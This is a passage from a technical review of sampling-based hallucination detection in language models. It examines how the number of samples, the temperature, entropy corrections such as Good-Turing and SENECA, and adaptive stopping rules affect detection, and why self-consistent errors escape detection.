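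A fact's suspicion score, when it is a plain average over samples, doesn't tend to be higher with fewer samples. If a fact appears in 80% of all samples, its score averages 0.2 whether the detector draws one sample or twenty. But when a sentence gets the score of its most suspicious fact, as in the better-performing versions of FactSelfCheck, its score tends to be too high with few samples because at least one fact is often missing by chance. If a sentence contains three such facts, which appear independently of one another, its score averages 0.49 with one sample, 0.35 with five and 0.28 with twenty, and approaches 0.20 as the number of samples grows.

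This effect is larger for sentences with more facts, so it can change how sentences are ranked. Sentences with more facts may also be false more often, since one wrong fact makes the whole sentence false. The detector would then do well with few samples partly because it ranked sentences with many facts as more likely to be false. This explanation would fit the observation that few samples overstate hallucination, but SelfCheckGPT's plain average wouldn't have this bias.

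Sawczyn and colleagues also suggest that the pattern arises because sentences in FavaMultiSamples are shorter and contain fewer facts, but their own statistics give this little support. Those sentences are longer on average than the ones in the biographies (30.3 tokens against 23.5) and contain only slightly fewer facts (2.97 against 3.24).

The way AUC-PR is calculated could also contribute, because some methods give a high AUC-PR to a detector that gives every sentence the same score. With the averaging method described earlier, such a detector would score 21.7 on this dataset, which is chance. Some software instead joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, starting at a precision of 100%. The same detector then gets (100 + 21.7)/2, or about 61. If the published curve was calculated this way, tied scores would inflate its early part, where there are few samples.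 With one sample, a fact's frequency score is either 0 or 1, so many sentences tie, whereas twenty samples allow 21 different values.

Sawczyn and colleagues drew the new samples from a later version of GPT-3.5 because the version that wrote the original answers was no longer available. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the two versions.

The AUC-PR alone can't distinguish better calibration from worse detection. A graph of scores against actual error rates, or precision and recall at a fixed threshold, would test the calibration claim directly.

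### A trained classifier that needs only three samples

HalluCounter's performance barely changes with the number of samples. For each response, a DeBERTa model measures entailment and contradiction with the question and with every other response. A classifier then labels the response true or false, and the system flags the question if at least half of its responses are labeled false. It therefore tests whether the language model tends to hallucinate on a question, rather than checking one main answer.

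Urlana and colleagues tested it on questions from the television show *Jeopardy!* and on a mix of science, maths and general-knowledge questions. They used seven sets of responses, six from individual models ranging from TinyLlama 1.1B to Llama 3 70B and one from a mix of models. Across the 14 combinations of question set and response set, going from three samples to ten changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, the F1 score by at most 0.01 and the balanced accuracy by at most 0.03. The changes included both gains and losses.

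Urlana and colleagues conclude that three samples are enough for their method, but they didn't test one or two, the range where other detectors improve fastest. Their classifier also gets information that extra samples don't provide, such as how well a response fits the question. Some versions take the text of the question and response as input, so they could learn which kinds of question a model usually gets wrong. A simple agreement share might therefore still improve with more than three samples, even though this classifier's results stay flat.

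The absolute scores also need caution. For TinyLlama on the *Jeopardy!* questions, the balanced accuracy was 0.93 and the AUROC was about 0.74. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false items that a detector flags and the share of true items that it passes. If both measures used the same scores and labels, a balanced accuracy of 0.93 would require an AUROC of at least 0.86. The two figures must therefore come from different scores or labels. Neither changes much with more samples.

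### A broader test on newer models

Pawar and colleagues give the strongest evidence that detection does not improve steadily with more samples. They drew 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 samples per question on six text datasets, including trivia, questions about passages, finance and law questions, and summaries of invented financial reports. They tracked the best version of semantic entropy and three kinds of detector that use token probabilities. One, TopK, averages the uncertainty about each token over all samples and adds the variation in confidence between samples. The other two are classifiers that combine token probabilities with semantic entropy.

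More samples didn't consistently raise the AUROC for any of the four. Ten samples gave the highest average across the six datasets, so doubling to twenty brought no average gain, but the best number differed between datasets.

Pawar and colleagues studied GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, but they don't name the model they used for the sample counts on text, so that result can't be attributed to GPT-5.4. They do report results for GPT-5.4 in a separate test, in which models read amounts from images of handwritten cheques. In that test, more samples generally improved the best semantic method for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, while the detectors that use token probabilities changed little. This evidence is weaker because outside software scored the test and the researchers couldn't fully verify it. One of their tables also lists only GPT-4.1-mini for this test.

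Each dataset has only 30 to 200 questions. At ten samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 on the finance and law questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.59. On the smallest dataset, the interval for TopK ran from 0.50 to 0.90. Differences in AUROC of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance, so the results don't prove that going from ten samples to twenty worsens detection, though they make a large gain on every dataset unlikely.

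In these tests, the samples often showed no disagreement for semantic entropy to measure. When the model's answer was false, all its samples fell into a single group in 39% of cases on an ambiguous trivia set and in 99% on the financial summaries. The entropy is then zero, the same as for a true answer that the model always repeats.

Some of this apparent agreement may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their encodings, which can merge answers that have nearly the same wording but different facts. One false answer in their data gave 15 December 2021 when the correct year was 2022. If answers with these two years are grouped together, even a hundred samples won't reveal the disagreement.

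Results from von Neumann entropy, a measure that skips the grouping, support this explanation. It uses the similarities between samples directly, so small differences still affect the score. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, it had an AUROC of 0.75, while ordinary semantic entropy had 0.49 with the same ten samples. On the cheques, the figures were 0.77 and 0.50. The advantage wasn't general, though. On GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, von Neumann entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance.

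### Answers that rarely match

The smallest-group rule can't work until at least two samples agree. Prasad and colleagues, whose training method rejects the least common answer, ran into this problem on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. Each answer is a whole table, and tables that differ in even one cell count as different answers. Eight samples were enough for their maths problems, but they drew 16 for each puzzle because two tables rarely matched. In the first round of training, they accepted the most common answer even if it had only two votes.

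The number of samples makes a large difference here. If a model's most probable table has a probability of 10%, the chance that it appears at least twice is 19% with eight samples and 49% with 16. So even 16 samples often include no two matching tables.

### What a ranking score leaves out

Most of these tests use AUROC, AUC-PR or a rank correlation, which measure how well a detector orders answers from least to most suspicious. But a user has to choose a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the chosen threshold.

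Suppose two detectors rank 1,000 answers from most to least likely to be false. Of these answers, 400 are false, and both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75. Detector A ranks half of the false answers above all the other answers and puts the rest in random order. Detector B ranks half of the true answers below all the other answers and puts the rest in random order. The user accepts false alarms on 5% of the true answers, or 30 in all.

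| | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 210 | 30 | 53% | 88% |
| Detector B | 40 | 30 | 10% | 57% |

The same can happen when one detector uses more samples. In the first population of the previous section, the AUROC of the agreement share hardly changed between five and ten samples. Over the same range, the any-disagreement rule's precision fell by 13 points and the agreement-threshold rule's rose by about 5, and neither change would be visible in a plot of AUROC against the number of samples.

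Sawczyn and colleagues report enough data to compare the two kinds of measure at one number of samples. They had GPT-4o check 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 biographies against Wikipedia, and it labeled 67.5% of them unsupported. The table gives their AUC-PR scores, along with precision and recall calculated from their counts of right and wrong flags.

| | AUC-PR | Recall | Precision | True facts flagged by mistake |
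|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSelfCheck, comparing facts with the samples' text | 93.4 | 95% | 81% | 47% |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt score | 86.2 | 95% | 74% | 68% |

At this threshold, FactSelfCheck flags almost half of the true facts, despite its high AUC-PR of 93.4. Its precision is 81%, only 13 points above what random flagging would achieve. The threshold gave the best F1 score on the same data, so results on new data will probably be somewhat worse.

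F1 combines precision and recall by dividing twice their product by their sum. It depends on a threshold, but doesn't show the balance between the two. A precision and recall of 75% each give an F1 of 0.75, and so do a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%. HalluCounter's steady F1 therefore doesn't show whether it flags more answers with ten samples than with three. The share of questions it flagged fell slightly in most cases. For Mistral 7B on the *Jeopardy!* questions, it fell from 59% with three samples to 55% with ten.

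Pawar and colleagues used a measure closer to what a user needs, recall with false alarms limited to between 1% and 15% of the true answers. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many more hallucinations in the finance and law questions and in the cheques, but hardly any more in the financial summaries. They tested only one number of samples per dataset (ten for text and twenty for cheques), so the results don't show how recall changes as samples are added.

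### Running a checker three times

The clearest measured rise in recall comes from a related design, which checks answers against a reference text instead of looking for disagreement among samples. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without seeing the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim with guideline passages, which the software retrieved in four different ways. The paper tests the effect of repeating this check and keeping every flag, much as the any-disagreement rule keeps every contradiction.

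One run found 35.6% to 41.2% of the confirmed hallucinations, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Both ranges are too high because they leave out questions that the checker never flagged.

Only 47% of the claims that the checker rejected on its first pass were real hallucinations. The researchers examined all 606 rejected claims, counting repeats in different runs and retrieval settings. They found 284 real hallucinations, 235 mistakes by the checker, 50 deviations from an outside source and 37 claims that reflected a different version of a guideline. Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the retrieval settings.

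Combining runs also combines their false alarms. Three runs together caught about twice as many real hallucinations as one. Precision would rise from 47% to about 64% if every run produced the same false alarms, but would fall to about 37% if each run produced different ones, tripling the total. We can't tell from recall alone which case is closer to the truth.

A doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without knowing its verdicts. The researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were hallucinations (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Even a small rate can mean many missed hallucinations, because the checker accepted so many claims. The study made 1,920 checks of whole answers (160 questions, four retrieval settings and three runs). If each check accepted six claims, the estimate would imply about 370 missed hallucinations, with a range of about 80 to 770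 based on the confidence interval. The audit confirmed 284 hallucinations.

### How temperature changes the value of a sample

An extra sample helps only if it can differ from the others. At a very low temperature, nearly all samples repeat the model's most probable answer, even when the model assigns substantial probability to other answers. At a high temperature, samples disagree even on questions that the model would otherwise answer the same way almost every time.

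The next table shows this for the any-disagreement rule with five samples. For simplicity, each answer is a single token, and the main answer is always the most probable one. At temperature 1, the true answer has a probability of 0.95, and its only alternative has 0.05. One false answer has a probability of 0.8, and its only alternative has 0.2. The other false answer has a probability of 0.5, and its two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.2.

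| Temperature | True answer (0.95) flagged | False answer (0.8) flagged | False answer (0.5) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 26% | 88% |
| 1 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 2 | 64% | 87% | 99% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches most of the unstable errors, but it misses most of the more stable ones. Taking more samples can catch some of those. With twenty samples at 0.5, the rule catches the more stable error 70% of the time and flags the true answer 5% of the time. With twenty samples at 2, it flags the true answer 98% of the time. The right number of samples therefore depends on the temperature. The software applies the temperature at every token, so small changes can add up in longer answers.

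The effect of temperature also differs between datasets. Pawar and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. On AmbigQA, the ambiguous trivia set, the average AUROC of their best-performing type of classifier was highest at a temperature of 0.5, where it reached 0.70, and fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance, at 1.2. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, it rose from 0.63 at 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2.

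On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose samples all fell into one group dropped from 89% to 79% at higher temperatures, which gave the classifier more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, however, the classifier did best at the temperature where the most questions had a single group. AmbigQA questions have several valid answers, so extra variation can easily produce another correct answer instead of exposing a false one. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial can be 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Each dataset has only about 200 questions, so the exact best temperatures are uncertain.

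Models also differ in how much temperature affects their answers. In the repeated multiple-choice tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 made most of Llama 3 8B's consistent errors inconsistent, but few of Llama 3.3 70B's.

Training can make a model's samples more uniform, as lowering the temperature does. Prasad and colleagues found that their models gave more uniform samples after each round of training, so they drew their extra samples at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7.

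Manakul et al., Sawczyn et al. and Zhang et al. all drew their samples at a temperature of 1. Their curves would probably level off at different points at another temperature, but none of them tested this.

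## How many samples are enough?

In most of the experiments above, detectors improved little after five to ten samples. But ten samples can still miss many of the answers a model would give, so a detector can rank questions well and still badly underestimate how much the model's answers vary. The number of samples needed depends on whether the aim is to decide which answers to flag or to measure disagreement.

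### Answers the model has not given yet

If a model gives an answer with probability q, the chance that none of n samples contains it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For an answer the model gives 10% of the time, that chance is 59% with five samples, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* illustrates the problem using a model whose second most common answer is half as probable as the first, the third a third as probable, and so on. With five possible answers, the probabilities are about 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%. On average, ten samples include the rarest answer 0.88 times and miss about one of the five answers.

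Entropy calculated from the observed shares is therefore too low on average. Suppose the true probabilities in the station example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90. The entropy of the samples averages 0.37 with two samples, 0.67 with five, 0.78 with ten and 0.89 with a hundred.

Entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average, and answers missing from the samples are only part of the reason. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the true entropy is 0.69. An even split among the samples gives exactly 0.69, and any uneven split gives less. With ten samples the average estimate is 0.64, even though both answers nearly always appear. When the number of samples n is large compared with the number of possible answers K, the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n). With few samples and many possible answers, it can be much larger. For example, 50 equally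 likely answers have an entropy of 3.91, but ten samples can't give an estimate above 2.30.

Using token probabilities doesn't solve this problem in the usual version of semantic entropy, because that version rescales the probabilities of the observed groups to add up to 1, which discards the information that some probability is missing. In the same study, this version fell short by almost as much as the version that only counts samples.

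### An answer seen once

A single appearance says little about an answer's true probability. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Appearances | Observed share | 95% interval for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |

In the station example, 1921 appeared once in ten samples. The model might give that year anywhere from once in 400 attempts to almost half the time. If 1921 appeared only once in a hundred samples, we could at least rule out that it is a common answer.

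These intervals apply to an answer chosen before sampling. If someone notices an answer because it appeared once, its true probability tends to be lower than its share of the samples. For example, if a model has 50 possible answers with a probability of 2% each, most of the answers that appear in ten samples will appear only once. Each of these will make up 10% of the samples, five times its true probability.

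### The Good-Turing correction

Answers seen only once are more informative as a group than individually, because their number can be used to estimate how much the samples are still missing. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

The fraction f1/n estimates the chance that the next sample gives a new answer, where f1 is the number of answers that appear exactly once among the n samples. Only those f1 samples would have given a new answer if drawn last, because each of the rest shares its answer with at least one other sample.

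Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Then n = 10, the number of groups k is 5, and f1 = 3.

chance of a new answer = f1/n = 3/10 = 0.3

coverage = 1 − f1/n = 0.7

estimated number of distinct answers = k/coverage = kn/(n − f1) = 50/7 = 7.1

The model has given five answers, and the estimate suggests about two more, which share 30% of the probability.

Dividing k, the number of distinct answers observed, by the coverage gives the exact number of possible answers only if every answer is equally likely. Coverage here means the total probability of the observed answers, as *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) defines it, not the fraction of possible answers observed. If five observed answers have 70% of the probability and the other 30% is spread over 30 answers with 1% each, the true number is 35, and the samples have revealed only a seventh of them. Unseen answers are usually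 rarer than seen ones, so the estimate tends to be too low.

The coverage is also uncertain. McCabe and Huang cite a result that, for the least favorable distributions, the mean squared error of f1/n is at least about 0.608/n. For ten samples, this large-sample formula gives a typical error of 0.25, almost as large as the 0.3 in the example.

The corrected entropy uses the coverage in two steps. First, the software multiplies each observed share by the coverage to get a reduced probability, q. Then it divides each answer's contribution by the chance that the answer would appear at all among n samples:

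corrected entropy = −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

In the example, the shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.35, 0.14, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07. An answer with a probability of 0.07 appears in only 52% of sets of ten samples, so its contribution to the entropy nearly doubles to make up for similarly rare answers that didn't appear. The entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.81.

The correction can't account for unseen answers when no sampled answer appears exactly once. If all ten samples agree, f1 is 0, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the entropy stays at 0. If all ten differ, the estimated coverage is 0 and the formula for the number of answers divides by zero.

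Grouping errors also distort the estimate. If ten samples all give the same answer but the software puts two paraphrases in separate groups of their own, the counts are 8, 1 and 1, and the estimated number of answers is 3.75 instead of 1.

### A hybrid estimate

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* combines the Good-Turing estimate with a second one that doesn't need fixed groups. The second estimate treats the samples as a network, in which the link between two samples is stronger when an entailment model has higher confidence that each entails the other. The estimate is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix calculated from the links. It is 1 if all samples fully entail one another and n if none of the n samples entails any other. Partly similar samples give values in between, such as 2.6.

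The hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates. If every sample is in its own group, it uses only the network estimate. For the groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a network estimate of 6 would leave the result at 7.1, while an estimate of 8 would raise it to 8 and lower the coverage to 5/8, or 0.63. The hybrid then uses that coverage in the entropy formula above.

The study tested this on four question sets and five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown, so the study used semantic entropy from 100 samples as the reference and measured how close each method came to that reference with ten samples. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

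| Questions and model | No correction | Good-Turing coverage | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Gemma 3 12B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Mistral 7B | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| BioASQ, Gemma 3 12B | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

The hybrid had the smallest error in all 20 combinations. The gain was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each. For Gemma on BioASQ, the typical error (the square root of the value in the table) fell from 1.34 to 0.83. An error of 0.83 is still large, since the uncorrected entropy of ten samples can't exceed 2.30.

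The correction can also overshoot. On three questions, Gemma gave only two different answers in 100 samples, but the rare one appeared among the first ten. The reference entropy was below 0.05 on all three, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times too high even when it used all 100 samples.

### Do better estimates catch more false answers?

The same study compared how well eleven methods detect wrong answers and gave a 95% confidence interval for each method's rank. The hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth. Entropy with only the Good-Turing correction and entropy with no correction both ranked between seventh and eleventh. The network estimate alone ranked between first and third, although it makes no allowance for unseen answers. The improvement in detection therefore probably came more from the network's finer measure of similarity than from the correction for unseen answers.

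A more accurate entropy estimate can even rank answers worse. This can happen with two questions that have ten samples each, where the main answer to each question comes from its largest group of samples.

| Group sizes | Agreement share of the main answer | Entropy without correction | Entropy with Good-Turing correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 2 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.43 |

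The correction reverses the ranking of the two questions, making the second look more suspicious than the first. Three of the second question's answers appeared only once, which suggests that further samples would produce new ones. That may well be true, but it isn't clear why a main answer with 70% agreement should be less reliable than one with 40%.

The gap is widest on questions with several right answers. One of the four question sets contains 131 such questions, including one that asks for a piece by Beethoven. A good estimator should give that question a high entropy even if the model always answers it correctly.

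### SHADE and SENECA

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes SHADE, one of two methods from that year that build on this work. SHADE also counts how many answers appeared exactly twice. For the groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, its coverage formula gives 0.74 instead of 0.70. SHADE then combines the resulting count with a network estimate. When coverage is high, it averages the two, with less weight on the network estimate as coverage rises. When coverage is low, it uses a smooth approximation of the larger one.

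Pan and colleagues used 100 samples per question as the reference. The table gives the average error in the number of distinct answers and the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers, which they report for up to ten samples.

| Samples | Count error, no correction | Count error, hybrid | Count error, SHADE | AUROC, uncorrected entropy | AUROC, SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.52 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
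| 8 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.05 | | |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.14 | | |

A correction for unseen answers should help most when there are few samples, and SHADE's largest gain in detection is at five samples. With ten, SHADE counts answers more accurately than the uncorrected method but detects errors slightly less well. Its improvement on the hybrid's count error does not shrink steadily as samples are added, going from 19% with five samples to 2% with ten and 17% with fifty.

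The differences in AUROC are too small to support firm conclusions. Pan and colleagues list uncorrected entropy and discrete semantic entropy as separate methods, although they describe both as using the same formula. At ten samples, uncorrected entropy has an AUROC of 0.705 and discrete semantic entropy has 0.649. This gap must come from a difference in implementation, yet it is larger than any difference between SHADE and uncorrected entropy.

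SENECA, by McCabe and Huang, replaces the Good-Turing estimate f1/n with a self-consistent one. It starts with a guess m for the missing probability, reduces the observed shares to make room for it, and spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen answers. It then calculates how much probability a new set of n samples would miss on average, and adjusts m until it equals that average. For groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, with two unseen answers, m is about 0.20, compared with 0.30 from Good-Turing.

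McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on simulated distributions with 2 to 50 possible answers, using ten samples. When there were more than ten equally likely answers, the typical error was 1.39 without correction, 0.73 with Good-Turing coverage and 0.49 with SENECA. SENECA's advantage was smaller when a few answers dominated. In the most uneven family of distributions, also with more than ten answers, the errors were 0.81, 0.57 and 0.56, in the same order.

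McCabe and Huang then used the estimators to detect wrong answers from five language models on six question sets. SENECA and four other corrected estimators had average AUROCs within about 0.0006 of one another, though their errors in the simulation with equally likely answers ranged from 0.49 to 1.35. All five did better than ordinary semantic entropy, but the network estimate of the number of answers scored highest. McCabe and Huang point out that detection is a ranking task and doesn't strictly test how well a method estimates entropy.

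### A different number for each question

A fixed number of samples wastes some on questions where the result is already clear. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, let the number vary. Their method keeps a probability distribution over all the ways the model might divide its probability among answers, and updates it after each sample. Each possible division has an entropy. The method uses the average entropy as its estimate and the variance to measure how uncertain that estimate is. It also accounts for uncertainty about how many different answers the model could give, using the numbers of answers found on 200 training questions.

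The method stops sampling once the variance falls below a chosen level, γ. A larger γ means fewer samples and a rougher estimate. (An earlier version of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the explanation beside it makes the direction clear.)

The rule gives more samples to questions whose entropy is harder to estimate, though Ciosek and colleagues describe these as harder questions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every division of probability between them is equally plausible at the start, and the method sees only how many samples gave each answer. After ten samples, the standard deviation of the entropy estimate is 0.05 if the samples split five-five, and 0.16 if they split nine-one or all agree. Entropy changes little near an even split, so the rule would stop earlier on the evenly split question.

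Token probabilities help when all the samples agree. If the model generated "1874" with a probability of 0.95, the group of answers that mean 1874 must have a probability of at least 0.95, whatever the other samples contain. If only one other answer is possible, the entropy can't exceed 0.20. The method can therefore produce a useful score from a single sample. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, its AUROC was 0.73 with one sample, 0.77 with two and 0.79 with five, compared with 0.50, 0.70 and 0.78 for discrete semantic entropy.

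In the published version, Ciosek and colleagues report that the method needs 53% of the usual number of samples to reach the same AUROC, so about five samples are enough where ten were needed before. The earlier version reported 59%. The saving depends on token probabilities, which some current commercial models don't provide. Using the token probabilities of one answer can also work better than drawing a second sample. With Mistral on SQuAD, the token probabilities of a single low-temperature answer gave an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the method with two samples.

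Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, use the same kind of stopping rule, but they set the expected number of answers separately for each question, based on how improbable the important words in the first sample were, and steer later samples towards new answers. To steer a sample, the software finds the word whose removal changes the meaning most, replaces it with one of the model's next three choices, and lets the model finish the sentence. If an earlier sample began "It opened in 1874", for example, the model might have to continue from "It opened in 1878". The new answer counts in proportion to the probability of the replacement, so that steering doesn't make a rare answer look common.

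Sun and colleagues tested three models on four question sets. Their method's mean AUROC was 0.80 with an average of two samples per question and 0.86 with five, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 for the strongest alternative. The 12.6% gain reported in the abstract is the relative increase at two samples, equivalent to about 0.09 in AUROC. According to the abstract, the method also needs about 50% fewer samples for similar performance when the sampling budget is small.

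Part of the gain comes from varying the number of samples per question. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and two samples, plain semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76. Better estimation raised this to 0.80 with the number of samples fixed, and the full method, which also varies the number, reached 0.86. When the average was five samples per question, many questions about a given passage needed only one or two, while most SimpleQA questions used nearly all the samples allowed.

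Sun and colleagues drew three answers per question and counted the question as a hallucination if any of them was wrong, so these scores don't measure how well a method detects an error in the single answer a user reads. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the question would still count as a hallucination 49% of the time. The label therefore depends on how much the answers vary, which favors methods that measure variation well. On SimpleQA, 98.5% of the questions counted as hallucinations for Llama 2 7B, so the AUROC of 0.96 for that model depends on the other 1.5%.

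### Stopping when the verdict is settled

Both stopping rules are designed to estimate entropy precisely, but a detector only has to decide whether to flag an answer. With the agreement-threshold rule, sampling can stop as soon as the remaining samples can't change that decision. With ten samples and a cut-off of 0.7, four contradictions are enough to flag an answer and seven matches are enough to pass it.

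In the earlier population of 600 true answers with a repeat probability of 0.95, 300 false ones with 0.5 and 100 false ones with 1, this method takes 7.3 samples per answer on average and gives the same verdict on every answer as all ten samples would. The reduction is smaller than the 40% to 50% reported for the adaptive methods, but this method needs no token probabilities and no assumptions about the number of answers.

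### What errors and samples cost

The best number also depends on how much worse it is to miss a false answer than to flag a true one. Under the any-disagreement rule, the nth sample catches 300 × 0.5ⁿ more false answers in this population and adds 30 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ false alarms. The third sample catches 37.5 more false answers and adds 27 false alarms, but from the fourth on, each sample adds more false alarms than correct detections. If both errors are equally bad and the compute used for sampling doesn't matter, three samples is the best number.

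The next table gives the number of samples that minimizes the total penalty for other choices of penalties. In the last column, each sample adds 5% of the penalty for a false alarm, and the detector always draws the full number of samples.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best number if samples are free | Best number if samples cost 5% of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| half | 2 | 0 |
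| equal | 3 | 1 |
| 10 times | 7 | 5 |
| 100 times | 10 | 8 |

Zero means it is best not to check at all. Even when a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the best number of samples is only ten, because with ten the rule already detects nearly all the false answers it can.

Wang, Yan and colleagues similarly weighed effort against benefit in *Hallucination Detection for Generative Large Language Models by Bayesian Sequential Estimation* (2023). Their method limits how much outside evidence a detector retrieves, so it isn't a test of repeated sampling.

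For the agreement-threshold rule, the number of samples needed depends mainly on how far the repeat probabilities of false answers are from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, the detector needs about 17 samples to flag a false answer about 95% of the time if that answer's repeat probability is 0.5. If the repeat probability is 0.6, it needs about 65, because halving the distance to the cut-off requires roughly four times as many samples. If the repeat probability is 0.8, which is above the cut-off, taking more samples makes the detector more likely to miss the false answer.

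The smallest-group rule needs the most samples because it depends on comparing rare answers with one another. It takes about 160 samples for an answer with a probability of 10% to appear more often than one with a probability of 5% about 95% of the time. With ten samples, both may appear once or not at all. Flagging every answer outside the largest group doesn't require this comparison, so it needs only enough samples to identify the most common answer.

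Each extra sample takes computation to generate and to compare with other samples. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten samples, 190 for twenty and 4,950 for a hundred. Calculating a better estimate of the entropy adds little computation. Generating the answers took Ciosek and colleagues over a week on one graphics processor, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor.

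A detector can also do most of its computation in advance, as PINOSE does. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained similar classifiers to predict semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer. These classifiers add almost no computation per question, but they learn to predict disagreement rather than falsehood.

A developer with a set of labeled questions can choose the number of samples by experiment. Ciosek and colleagues generated 100 answers to each question, then drew smaller sets from them to test different sample sizes. A developer can do the same with 20 or 30 answers per question, count the misses and false alarms at each size, and weight each type of error by the harm it does. Changing the model or temperature changes how likely answers are to repeat, so the developer has to rerun the test after either change.

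## Which false answers does no number of samples reveal?

Checking for disagreement among samples can't detect self-consistent errors, which are false answers that a model repeats in every sample. Researchers have counted these errors in several models and tried to detect them by rewording the question or using a second model.

### When an error counts as self-consistent

*Too Consistent to Detect* takes a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if that answer is false, draws 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. It defines the error as self-consistent if all 15 samples mean the same as the first answer, according to a test of entailment in both directions, and as inconsistent otherwise.

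Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.98, all of 15 samples will match it 74% of the time, but all of 50 samples will match it only 36% of the time. An error can therefore count as self-consistent after 15 samples but not after 50, once a rare alternative has appeared. With 95% confidence, 15 matches out of 15 show only that the model gives other answers less than about 18% of the time. Fifty matches out of 50 lower that limit to about 6%.

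At a temperature above 0, almost any answer has at least a tiny probability, so a repeat probability of exactly 1 is an idealization. But in practice, disagreement among samples won't reveal a false answer that the model gives 9,999 times in 10,000.

The temperature of 0.5 also affects the label, because a lower temperature makes samples more uniform. Some of these errors would probably have looked inconsistent at temperature 1.

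### Larger models make about as many

The study counted both types of error in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

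Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. If a small model makes 800 inconsistent errors and 400 self-consistent ones, a detector that relies on disagreement can find at most 67% of the model's errors. If a larger, more accurate model makes 200 and 400, the limit is 33%.

To compare detectors, the study built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent, each with the same number of errors and true answers. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and both question sets.

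| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A score just below chance is expected, because self-consistent errors tie with most true answers and have lower entropy than any true answer whose samples disagree. If 8% of the true answers show some disagreement, the AUROC is 0.92/2, or 0.46. Two of semantic entropy's eight scores on self-consistent errors were slightly above 0.5, so a few of these errors must have had an entropy above 0 in the ten samples the detector used.

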